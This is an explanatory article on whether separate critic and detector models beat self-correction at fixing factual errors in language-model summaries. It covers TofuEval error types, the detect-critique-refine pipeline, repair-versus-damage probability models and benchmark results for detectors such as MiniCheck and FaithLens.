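# Separate critique models and the detect-critique-refine pipeline: do they beat a model correcting itself?

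## Errors in summaries and the three steps of repairing them

Post-hoc refinement means repairing a language model's output after the model has written it. Summaries written by language models sometimes contain claims that the source documents do not support, which researchers often call hallucinations. A developer who cannot retrain the model can still add a stage that finds these errors, describes them and rewrites the summary. One model can do all of this to its own output with no outside information, which is self-correction in the strict sense. The developer can also divide the steps among several models, hoping for better summaries.

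That division splits the work into distinct steps and assigns them to different models. Either change could help without the other, so an experiment has to show which one it tests.

### Factual consistency

Take an invented report of a council meeting:

> Eastmere council met on Tuesday. Councillor Ahmed reported that repairing the library roof would cost £40,000, of which the council has £25,000. The council voted to close the library for June while builders do the work. Councillor Price argued that the closure would hurt students preparing for exams. The council may extend the library's weekend hours in the autumn.

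A model summarises it like this:

> The council voted to close the library for June while builders repair the roof. Councillor Price reported that the repairs would cost £40,000. The council may extend weekend hours in the autumn.

The second sentence contains the only error. Ahmed gave the figure, while Price talked about exams. The sum is right and both councillors appear in the source, so a reader in a hurry would probably miss the error.

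This summary lacks factual consistency, which some papers call faithfulness. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) counts a summary sentence as consistent if the document states or implies it, and a whole summary as consistent only if every sentence is. This test compares the summary only with the document, so the sentence would still fail if Price really had given the same estimate at some other meeting. For the same reason, a summary that repeats a mistake in its source is consistent.

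A summary counts as inconsistent if even one of its sentences is, so error rates are much higher for summaries than for sentences. *TofuEval* is a collection of summaries that five language models wrote of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, with labels from professional linguists. When the models summarised the main topics of the interviews, an average of 17.5% of their sentences and 37.2% of their summaries were inconsistent. The best of the five, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had an error in 8.8% of sentences and 22.2% of summaries. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the gap between sentences and summaries follows from the definition and will persist.

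People do not always agree on the labels either. On the sentences that two linguists both judged, their agreement was 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the council meetings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreement came from annotators marking a sentence as inconsistent when it was only incomplete or off topic. Tang and colleagues then went through the written explanations and removed those labels.

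### Kinds of error

The three-step pipeline comes from *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which takes its error types from *TofuEval*. The table lists all seven types, each with a sentence that misreports the library passage in that way.

| Error type | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | A real property or event goes to the wrong person or thing | "Councillor Price reported that the repairs would cost £40,000." |
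| Opinion stated as fact | Someone's view appears without its owner | "The closure will hurt students preparing for exams." |
| Faulty inference | The evidence is in the source, but the conclusion does not follow | "The council is £25,000 short of the cost." |
| Wrong tense or modality | A "may" becomes a "will", or a plan becomes a past event | "The council will extend weekend hours in the autumn." |
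| Added information | The source does not contain the claim | "The library, which opened in 1911, will close for June." |
| Contradiction | The claim is the opposite of the source | "The council voted to keep the library open in June." |
| Nuanced meaning shift | A paraphrase changes the sense slightly | "The council voted to shut the library down in June." |

Common knowledge does not count as added information. A bad inference counts as a reasoning error only if the evidence it draws on is in the source; otherwise it counts as added information. One sentence can have several types of error at once.

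Real errors are often as mundane as the invented ones. One summary in *TofuEval* gives the combined job cuts at three carmakers as 300,000, but the source's figures of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 add up to 100,000. Another describes a trial as set to "begin" on Monday when it was due to resume. The repair depends on the error. A wrong reference needs a different name, added information usually needs deleting, and a faulty inference needs the sum redone.

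Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 this list both when it wrote critiques to train their own critic and when it scored the revised summaries. Training and grading therefore share one definition of an error, so the GPT-4 scores are not a fully independent check.

### Detector, critic and refiner

A detector, which some papers call a discriminator, is a model that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a sentence contains an error. Its detection rate is the share of faulty sentences it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of error-free sentences it flags. A critic writes feedback in ordinary language. A refiner rewrites the text, with or without a critique.

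Papers use the term "critic" differently. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the model that wrote the text, the critic and the refiner. Its critic may return any kind of feedback, including a single number, so a detector would count as a critic. The distinction between detection and critique matters here because a small classifier can deliver a verdict with little compute, while an explanation requires a model that can generate text.

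Wadhwa and colleagues call their pipeline Detect, Critique, Refine, or DCR. It takes a document *D*, a response *r* (here the summary) and the three models. It runs as follows.

1. The program splits *r* into sentences *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The library summary has three.
2. It opens an empty list *F* for the critiques.
3. It goes through the sentences one at a time and gives the detector the sentence, the full summary and the document. The detector returns 1 for an error and 0 for none. A detector that works returns 0, 1, 0 for the library summary.
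4. For each sentence that scored 1, the program calls the critic with the same three inputs. The critic returns a fine-grained critique, which names the faulty words, explains the error and proposes a fix. For the second sentence it might write that the document attributes the estimate to Councillor Ahmed, that the faulty words are "Councillor Price", and that "Councillor Ahmed" should replace them.
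5. The program adds that critique to *F*.
6. After the last sentence, it calls the refiner once with the document, the summary and everything in *F*, and tells it to make as few changes as possible. The result is the revised summary *r̂*.

In the library case the second sentence now begins "Councillor Ahmed reported", and the other two come back as they were. If the detector flags nothing, the summary stays as it is. (The printed pseudocode would call the refiner even then, with an empty list, but the accompanying text rules this out.)

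The program pools the critiques because edits can depend on each other. If the third sentence of the summary had begun "He added that", a new name in the second sentence would have changed who "he" was. Wadhwa and colleagues' conference poster shows the pipeline working on a real summary about California's high school exit exam. The critic writes two comments, one about a date and one about the judge, and the refiner receives both together.

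Each step depends on the one before. If the detector misses an error, the critic never sees that sentence, and no later step in DCR checks it again. False alarms are also a problem because the critic's prompt in DCR assumes that the sentence contains an error and asks for the reasons, without offering "no error" as an answer. If the detector had flagged the first sentence of the library summary, which is correct, the prompt would encourage the critic to invent an error, and the refiner would then be instructed to fix it.

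A critique can also be correct but incomplete. The exit exam summary claimed that the test "has caused controversy since its implementation in 2005". A critic trained by Wadhwa and colleagues flagged the year because the document doesn't give one, and proposed cutting "in 2005". The human annotator objected to both the year and the claim that the test had been controversial ever since its implementation. A refiner that follows the critique exactly would remove the year but leave the second error in place.

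### What makes a revision good

Wadhwa and colleagues set two conditions for a revised summary. First, the revision *r̂* must be more consistent with the document *D* than the original summary *r* was, so that *E*(*D*, *r̂*) > *E*(*D*, *r*), where *E* is a scoring function. They require improvement rather than perfection because judgements about what a text implies are partly subjective. Second, the revision must keep the original's style, structure and most of its content, which they check by counting word-level edits and reading samples. When the two conditions conflict, they put consistency first.

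The second condition is needed because consistency alone is easy to get. A refiner could repair the library summary by changing one name, but it could also delete the faulty nine-word sentence or replace the whole summary with "The council discussed the library." All three revisions are fully consistent with the source, but deleting the sentence loses the cost of the repairs, and the replacement summary is close to useless.

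Work on editing text to match evidence makes the same trade-off explicit. *RARR* (2022) describes a system that looks up evidence for a model's statements and edits them to fit. It scores a revision on attribution (how far the evidence supports it) and on preservation (how much of the original survives), and combines the two in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × attribution × preservation ÷ (attribution + preservation)

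The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A revision with perfect attribution and preservation of 0.3 scores only 0.46, while one with 0.9 on both scores 0.9. The choice of measure can decide which system looks best. In the same paper, *RARR* kept the original intent more than 90% of the time, compared with 6–40% for two rival editors. Yet one of those editors got a strong combined score on one dataset by making larger changes. *PURR* (2023), a later system for the same task, measures preservation by counting the characters that an edit inserts, deletes or replaces. This count is objective and easy to compute, but it does not distinguish a harmless rewording from the loss of a fact.

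When each output is either right or wrong, two rates serve the same purpose. The repair rate is the share of wrong outputs that revision corrects, and the damage rate is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong.

### Four arrangements

Wadhwa and colleagues compare the full pipeline with three simpler versions to find out what each step contributes. The table shows what each of the four versions does with the three-sentence library summary if every model works correctly. In all four, the refiner also receives the document and the summary.

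| Arrangement | Model calls | What else the refiner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Refine only | 1 refiner | An instruction to correct any inconsistency, or to copy the summary if there is none |
| Detect and refine | 3 detector, 1 refiner | An instruction to remove the inconsistencies, with no hint of where they are |
| Critique and refine | 3 critic, 1 refiner | Comments on all three sentences, two of which end in "no error" |
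| Detect, critique and refine | 3 detector, 1 critic, 1 refiner | One comment, on the sentence about the cost |

In the refine-only version, a single call has to detect whether the summary contains an error, find it and fix it. Adding a detector removes the first step from the refiner's task, but the refiner must still search the whole summary for the error. In critique and refine, the critic both detects and explains errors.

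Comparing detect and refine with the full pipeline shows what the critique adds once a detector has flagged an error. Comparing critique and refine with the full pipeline shows what the detector adds, but for the models that Wadhwa and colleagues trained themselves, the result also reflects differences in how the critics were trained. They trained the critic for critique and refine on an even mix of faulty and sound sentences, so it had to learn when to answer "no error", whereas the full pipeline's critic saw only texts that the detector had already flagged. The full pipeline did best with the smaller models and had a smaller advantage with GPT-4.

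### What "separate" can mean

Papers describe a critic as separate for any of three different reasons: it runs in a new call, it has different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or it has had its own training. Here, a separate critic is one whose weights differ from those of the model that wrote the text. A second call to the same model is only a separate step.

A new call changes the model's context. In the library case, the model that wrote "Councillor Price" would receive the document and the summary without the conversation in which it wrote the summary. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a change of this kind on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them either in the session that produced them or in a fresh one, where it saw only the finished piece. The fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%,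 and a single review in the old session had 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. F1 here combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A second review in the old session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song had to discard one run because its records could not be verified. It also cannot show whether using another model would help, because the weights were the same throughout.

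A model with different weights has different knowledge and blind spots, and usually a different level of ability. In a follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same pieces to reviewers from other developers. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by another model matched 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from variety. Song concludes that none of the comparisons isolates the effect of a different model, because swapping the model also changes its capability and the system instructions.

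Detecting more errors does not always lead to better outputs. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected errors at a higher rate than a reviewer from another model family, but only the other reviewer improved accuracy significantly. The self-reviewer also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct.

Wadhwa and colleagues start their critic and refiner from the same Llama model and train each separately for its own job, using examples that GPT-4 wrote. If such a critic detects that a summary names the wrong councillor, that may be because of GPT-4's examples rather than because the work is split between two models.

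Their experiments also provide little evidence about self-correction. On *TofuEval*, every critic they tried, including GPT-4, judged summaries written by other models. The closest test used a second dataset, UltraChat, for which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote the summaries. In one run, the same model, with no further training, acted as both critic and refiner, but the detector was a different model.

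## What probability predicts about adding a critic

Whether a round of revision raises accuracy depends on its repair and damage rates and on how many outputs were initially right. We can use these to calculate whether a critic should raise or lower accuracy.

### Two rates and a limit

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe revision as a process with two states. They work with computer programs, which count as right if they pass every test and wrong otherwise. In each round a right solution stays right with probability p_cc, and a wrong one becomes right with probability p_cw. The repair rate is therefore p_cw and the damage rate is 1 − p_cc. If a share *a* of the solutions is right before a round, the share afterwards is

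a′ = a × p_cc + (1 − a) × p_cw

Repairs and damage cancel out when a′ equals a. Solving for that level gives a limit, *L*:

L = p_cw ÷ (1 − p_cc + p_cw)

This is the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair and damage rates. Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows what happens elsewhere:

a′ − L = (p_cc − p_cw) × (a − L)

A right solution is normally more likely to stay right than a wrong one is to become right, so the factor p_cc − p_cw lies between 0 and 1. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and L by this factor, so accuracy rises toward L if it starts below and falls toward L if it starts above. If revision never made a right answer wrong, L would be 100% as long as revision had some chance of fixing a wrong one.

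Xie and colleagues use two hypothetical critics as examples. The weak one has a p_cc of 0.7 and a p_cw of 0.15, so its limit is 0.15 ÷ 0.45, or 33%. The strong one has a p_cc of 0.9 and a p_cw of 0.3, so its limit is 75%. "Weak" and "strong" refer only to these rates, not to how the critic compares with the generator. The table applies the first equation to several starting points.

| Accuracy before | After one round, weak critic | After one round, strong critic |
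|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 36% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 60% |
| 75% | 56.3% | 75% |
| 90% | 64.5% | 84% |

With the weak critic, the accuracy of a generator that is right half the time drops to 42.5%. It keeps 70% of its right answers (35 points) and corrects 15% of its wrong ones (7.5 points). A second round lowers accuracy to 38.4%. But the same critic doubles the accuracy of a generator that starts at 10%, so whether a critic helps depends partly on the generator's initial accuracy.

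*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) rearranges the condition so that revision helps if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate multiplied by the ratio of right to wrong outputs. That ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a refiner that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it damaged more than one in 19 of the right outputs. The ratio is also high for summaries when errors are counted by sentence. At GPT-3.5-Turbo's 8.8% error rate on the *TofuEval* interviews, it is 10.4.

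Reitich also gives an example in which accuracy fell even though the repair rate was higher than the damage rate. Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after seeing worked solutions by Mistral, a model that was much worse at the task. The second attempt repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers (40%) and damaged 114 of 419 right ones (27%). Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% because Llama had started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The helper supplied solutions rather than critiques, but the same calculation applies.

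### A simulation that picks the best attempt

A system can choose among its attempts instead of accepting the last revision. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the generator has a 10% chance of getting its first attempt right, and a discriminator chooses the final answer from the attempts it judges correct. The strong discriminator accepts 70% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, while the weak one accepts 60% and 30%. They compared the two critics with no critic, which amounts to making independent attempts, and ran the simulation 50,000 times.

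Both critics did better than independent attempts. With a strong discriminator and no critic, the success rate soon levelled off, and a strong critic with a weak discriminator could beat it.

Without a critic, 7% of all attempts are right and accepted, while 18% are wrong and accepted, so a program that picks at random among the accepted attempts will be right about 28% of the time in the long run, however many attempts it makes. The strong critic changes the attempts, and 75% of them are eventually right. Even the weak discriminator would then choose a right answer 86% of the time.

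But the 10% starting point favours the critics because it is below both limits. For a generator that is right half the time, the same calculation gives 78% for independent attempts with the strong discriminator, and adding the weak critic would cut this to 64%. The simulation supports using a weak critic on problems that the generator mostly fails, but most summary sentences are not that hard for it.

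### Net gain in a three-step pipeline

In the detect-critique-refine pipeline, the repair rate is the product of three other rates. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sentences in a batch of summaries are faulty. The rates below are illustrative; the next section covers measured ones.

1. The detector has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. It flags 70 of the 100 faulty sentences and 180 of the 900 sound ones.
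2. The critic names the right error in 90% of the 70 faulty sentences, which makes 63.
3. The refiner fixes 90% of those 63, which makes 56.7.

The pipeline repairs 56.7 sentences on average, but it also sends the refiner critiques of 180 correct sentences. The number of faulty sentences stays at 100 if the refiner damages 31.5% of those 180 (56.7 ÷ 180). It falls to about 61 if the refiner damages 10% of them, and rises to 133 if it damages half.

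In general, the net number of sentences repaired is

N × [e × D × C × R − (1 − e) × F × M]

Here *N* is the number of sentences and *e* is the share that are faulty. *D* and *F* are the detection and false-alarm rates. *C* is the share of detected errors that the critic names correctly, and *R* is the share of those correctly named errors that the refiner fixes. *M* is the share of wrongly flagged sentences that the refiner damages. In the next table, one part of the example changes at a time.

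| Change to the example | Faulty sentences repaired | Sound sentences sent for repair | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 180 | 31.5% |
| Detection rate of 0.9 | 72.9 | 180 | 40.5% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1 | 56.7 | 90 | 63% |
| 50 faulty sentences instead of 100 | 28.4 | 190 | 14.9% |
| No detector, and the critic finds fault with every sentence | 81 | 900 | 9% |

Without the detector (last row), the pipeline repairs 24 more sentences but could also damage any sound sentence. Halving the number of errors cuts the break-even point by more than half, so a pipeline that helps today's generator could make a better one's output worse.

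The formula gives all errors equal weight and counts a deleted sentence as a repair. It also assumes that the refiner leaves unflagged sentences alone. In the example, the detector leaves 720 sound sentences unflagged, and a refiner that spoiled 1% of them would add about seven more errors.

### Do the rates stay fixed?

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit and tested it on models revising their own answers. They built on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which had separated the probability of keeping a right answer from the probability of fixing a wrong one. They estimated both probabilities from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for the combinations they tried, which drew on eight models and eight datasets.

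For Llama3-8B, both rates stayed almost constant between rounds. Its accuracy converged on the same limit whether Yang and colleagues set the starting accuracy at 0%, 100% or in between. When they prompted it with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the limit was below its starting accuracy and its score dropped towards that limit. Their design favours constant rates, though, because the model saw only its latest answer in each round.

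Assuming fixed rates gives less accurate predictions for the results that Xie and colleagues report for a critic they trained with reinforcement learning. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition programming problems, the generator solved 7.88% of problems alone. One round of critique and revision corrected wrong solutions to 4.73% of all problems and broke correct solutions to 0.85%, bringing the total solved to 11.76%. These figures imply a repair rate of 5.1% and a damage rate of 10.8%. If both rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five. Measured accuracy was 14.18%, 15.15% and 16.24%.

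Part of the shortfall probably comes from the stopping rule. The loop ends once the critic judges a solution correct, so a wrong solution that passes is never revised. Early rounds may also fix the easier errors and leave the harder ones. Suppose a refiner starts with 100 wrong outputs. In each round it has a 0.4 probability of fixing each of 50 of them, and it can never fix the other 50. On average, it repairs 20 in the first round, a rate of 20%, and 12 of the remaining 80 in the second, or 15%, although its ability hasn't changed.

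Rates can also change with the mix of tasks. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting, then predicted accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, a single pair of rates was off by less than one percentage point. When they all came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Rates could also change with the generator. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction. If so, a repair rate measured on a weaker model's drafts will be too high for a stronger model's.

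### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.9 and 0.9 is correct only if each rate applies to the sentences that reach that step. Testing each component separately on all 100 faulty sentences could give misleading rates. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and every component handles them perfectly. On the other half, the detector's success rate is 0.4 and the critic's and refiner's are each 0.8. The averages are still 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, but the pipeline repairs 62.8 sentences instead of 56.7, because the errors the detector misses are ones the critic and refiner are also more likely to fail on.

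Dependence between the detector's and the critic's errors can also make the output worse. Both may wrongly flag a sound sentence because it paraphrases its source loosely, and the refiner then receives a plausible argument for a change that would damage it.

Reitich ran three models in a row to test whether the rates from successive steps can be combined to predict final accuracy. Mistral answered a problem, answered again after seeing Llama's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to verify and fix. The predictions were within four to seven points for most groups of held-out problems, but were off by 11 and 12 points for two of them. This is accurate enough for a rough forecast, but a developer who needs to know whether a pipeline gains or loses a few points has to test the whole pipeline.

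The example's 90% fix rate may also be too high. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep a wrong answer even after receiving a targeted critique written by someone or something with access to the right answer. At a 60% fix rate, the example pipeline would repair only 37.8 sentences and break even at a damage rate of 21%.

### Errors that the generator and critic share

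A critic needs to catch the errors its own generator makes. If a model attributes the library estimate to the wrong councillor because it misread the passage, a critic with the same weights may misread it the same way. A good detection rate on other models' errors wouldn't reveal this.

Suppose the detector in the worked example shares half of the generator's misreadings and never flags them. The detection rate falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the number of repairs drops to 28.4, and the break-even point halves to 15.8%. Further rounds can't fix the shared errors, because the detector passes those sentences every time.

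The main theoretical reason to use a separate critic is that it might make different mistakes from the generator, though different weights don't guarantee this. Two models trained on much the same text can share a misconception, and a critic fine-tuned from the generator starts with all of the generator's misconceptions. *Position* (2025), a paper about systems that combine many language-model calls, describes building agents with decorrelated errors as an open problem.

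### Is checking easier than writing?

Self-correction depends on a model being able to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap. A generator *f* writes many answers to each question, 128 in their experiments. A verifier *g* scores them, and the program keeps only those with high scores. The gap is the improvement in average accuracy, *J*:

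gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

If 50% of the answers are right before filtering and 60% afterwards, the gap is 10 percentage points. When f and g are the same model, the gap shows how much the model could gain from its own judgement. It measures the effect of selecting answers, not rewriting them, so it is better evidence about detectors than about critics.

On maths problems, nearly all methods of self-checking failed to improve the smallest models' results. When Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers, the gain from checking grew with the verifier's capability, measured by training compute, and shrank with the generator's. They suggest that a better generator's errors are harder to detect.

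Even when a task is easier to check than to solve in principle, checking may not be easier for a given model. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one, yet of four Qwen-2 models, only the largest gained from checking its own solutions, with accuracy rising from 8.8% to 25.8%. On trivia questions, none of the four gained as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues argue that this is because answering and checking both depend on whether the model learned the fact in training.

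*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. A model may therefore have a useful gap for facts that it has seen often enough to recognise but too rarely to recall. Recognition also survived better when training moved on to unrelated facts, but when the correct answer changed, the models accepted both the old answer and the new one. Davidson and colleagues tested whether models would accept a true answer and reject a false one when the researchers supplied both, whereas Song and colleagues filtered a model's own answers.

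Checking a summary requires less recall than either kind of question does because the evidence is in the document. The detector compares one sentence with the source, while the generator has to choose what to include and put it into words. This is a reason to expect some gap, although neither study tested summaries.

### Can a model learn anything from rereading itself?

Some theoretical work suggests that self-correction is futile because a critique from the same weights can't contain anything new. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for models that train on their own outputs. It uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Let P_t be the model's parameters after round *t* and *X* the ability it is trying to acquire. The next parameters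 depend only on the current ones and random noise, so

I(P_t+1; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. External data or a check against the truth would break the assumption and could add information.

The theorem is sound, but rereading a summary can still help. The theorem implies that a revised summary cannot contain more information about the council meeting than the document and the model's weights contain together, and the first draft usually contains much less. If the draft names Price and the document names Ahmed, a second reading can recover the right name without creating any information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that extra computation can improve access to information already in the inputs. For example, the largest Qwen-2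 model gained 17 points on sudoku without outside help.

The argument does apply when neither the document nor the weights contain the answer. A model that doesn't know when the library opened won't find out by rereading a report that omits the date. Repetition also has diminishing returns. When Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models had checked themselves, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

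To check factual consistency, a separate critic needs to read the document more accurately than the generator did, or at least make different mistakes. It doesn't usually need knowledge the generator lacks.

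## How well each step matches human judgement

*TofuEval* makes it possible to test detectors and critics separately. Tang and colleagues used 50 interviews and 50 council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long, with three topics for each. Linguists labelled 3,966 summary sentences and explained each error in writing, so researchers can compare a detector's verdicts with the labels and a critic's feedback with the explanations. The linguists did not write corrected summaries, so tests of refiners need another standard.

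### How MiniCheck and AlignScore work

Wadhwa and colleagues use a model called MiniCheck as the detector in their pipeline. It reads a document and one sentence and returns a score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 means that the document supports the sentence. The strongest version at its release has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 create training examples. One of their two methods works like this:

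1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts. "The library will close in June for roof repairs" contains two, the month and the reason.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the month, these could be "The library will close for the month after the book fair" and "The book fair takes place in May".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
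4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows, the claim and the new document become an example of an unsupported claim.

Without the date of the book fair, the document still mentions the library, the closure and the roof. A model that only looks for matching words would get this example wrong, so MiniCheck has to learn to check every fact and combine evidence from different sentences. The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time to find which deletions leave the summary unsupported. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, to which Tang, Laban and Durrett added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing collection of difficult inference problems.

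AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, has 355 million parameters and learned from 4.7 million examples of seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits a long document into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against every chunk and keeps the sentence's highest score. It then averages these scores to rate the whole summary. A correct sentence that combines facts from two distant parts of a meeting may score low because no single chunk supports all of it.

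Neither detector identifies the faulty words, so the pipeline still needs a critic. MiniCheck also reads each sentence without the rest of the summary, so it has to infer who "he" is in a sentence that begins "He added". This may not matter much, since MiniCheck's average score fell by 0.6 points when GPT-4 rewrote such sentences to make sense alone.

### Balanced accuracy

Most summary sentences are correct, so ordinary accuracy rewards a detector for doing nothing. If 10% of sentences are faulty, a detector that never flags any is right 90% of the time. Studies that use *TofuEval* usually report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and sound sentences:

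balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

A detector that gives every sentence the same verdict scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The example detector in the previous section, with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, scores 75%.

Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can have very different effects in a pipeline. The table compares three hypothetical detectors that all score 75%. As before, 100 of 1,000 sentences are faulty, and the critic and refiner each succeed 90% of the time. The refiner damages 20% of the sound sentences that the detector flags.

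| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty sentences repaired | Sound sentences flagged | Net change in faulty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 77.0 | 405 | +4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 56.7 | 180 | −21 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 44.6 | 45 | −36 |

The detector that finds the most errors makes the summaries slightly worse. A developer choosing a detector therefore needs to know both rates, but most published comparisons give only their average.

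### What detectors achieve

Across the ten datasets in *MiniCheck*, the specially trained 770-million-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4, the best general model of the time, with an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% compared with 75.3%. AlignScore averaged 70.4%. Checking all 13,000 test sentences cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Other general models did much worse. Tang and colleagues had three of their five summarisers, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of WizardLM, check the summaries. On sentences about the main topics of the interviews, the models' balanced accuracy was 61.6%, 59.8% and 54.5%. They checked each other's summaries as well as their own, so this does not test self-correction alone, but models this close to chance would probably have missed many of their own errors.

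Asking for an explanation along with the verdict made smaller models less reliable. Vicuna-13B judged the interview sentences three times, and its agreement with itself fell from 0.35 to 0.11 when it also had to explain its verdicts (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4's agreement barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95. This supports separating detection from critique when the models are small.

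How well detectors work also depends on the type of error. Detectors of all kinds were fairly good at spotting added information, perhaps because it often introduces a name or event that is missing from the document. GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, caught only about half of these errors, roughly 30 percentage points below the specialised detectors. Added information is more common in summaries of topics that a document barely mentions, and these summaries were easier to check. In the interviews, GPT-4 scored 80.2% on such topics and 64.9% on the main ones.

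*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 324 sentences from the interview summaries and 328 from the meetings. It also had pairs of models debate each verdict. Each model gave an answer with its reasons, read the other's answer and answered again, until the two agreed or reached ten rounds. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Interviews | Council meetings |
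|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.8% | 69.8% |
| AlignScore | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 77.7% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3% | 80.2% |

Debates between two copies of one model added almost nothing and sometimes lowered the score. The mixed pair beat the better single model by 1.6 points on the interviews and 2.5 on the meetings. The gain seems to come from the difference between the models, since a second copy did not help, but it is small. If about a fifth of the sentences were faulty, as in *TofuEval* as a whole, each test set had around 60 errors, and detecting two or three more would account for the whole gain.

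The second model also has to be good enough to help. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% on the interviews, and pairing it with GPT-4o gave 71.1%, one point below GPT-4o alone. When the two disagreed, Llama usually switched to GPT-4o's answer, but in 18% of these cases GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer from Llama.

Debate rarely settled the difficult cases. Wan and colleagues broke down the results by round. The models agreed before any discussion on 751 sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 76.2%. They agreed after one round on another 50, with a balanced accuracy of 52.7%, close to chance. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

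### Newer detectors

Recent detectors do considerably better. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to give a verdict and an explanation together, using training explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2. They discarded examples with a wrong verdict and explanations that did not make the untrained Llama model more confident of the correct verdict. They then trained FaithLens further with reinforcement learning, giving it one reward for a correct verdict and another when its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict.

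The next table gives results on *TofuEval* in macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for faulty and sound sentences. These figures are therefore not comparable with the balanced accuracies above. The MiniCheck here is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

| Detector | Interviews | Council meetings |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 83.5% | 91.4% |
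| o3 | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| MiniCheck | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| AlignScore | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 76.9% |

FaithLens beats MiniCheck by about ten points on both sets. The Llama model it is built on scored 50.8% on the interviews before training, so the gain came from training rather than size. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the labels because earlier work had found that 9.1% of examples in the original benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Some of the apparent detector errors in older studies may therefore be errors in the labels.

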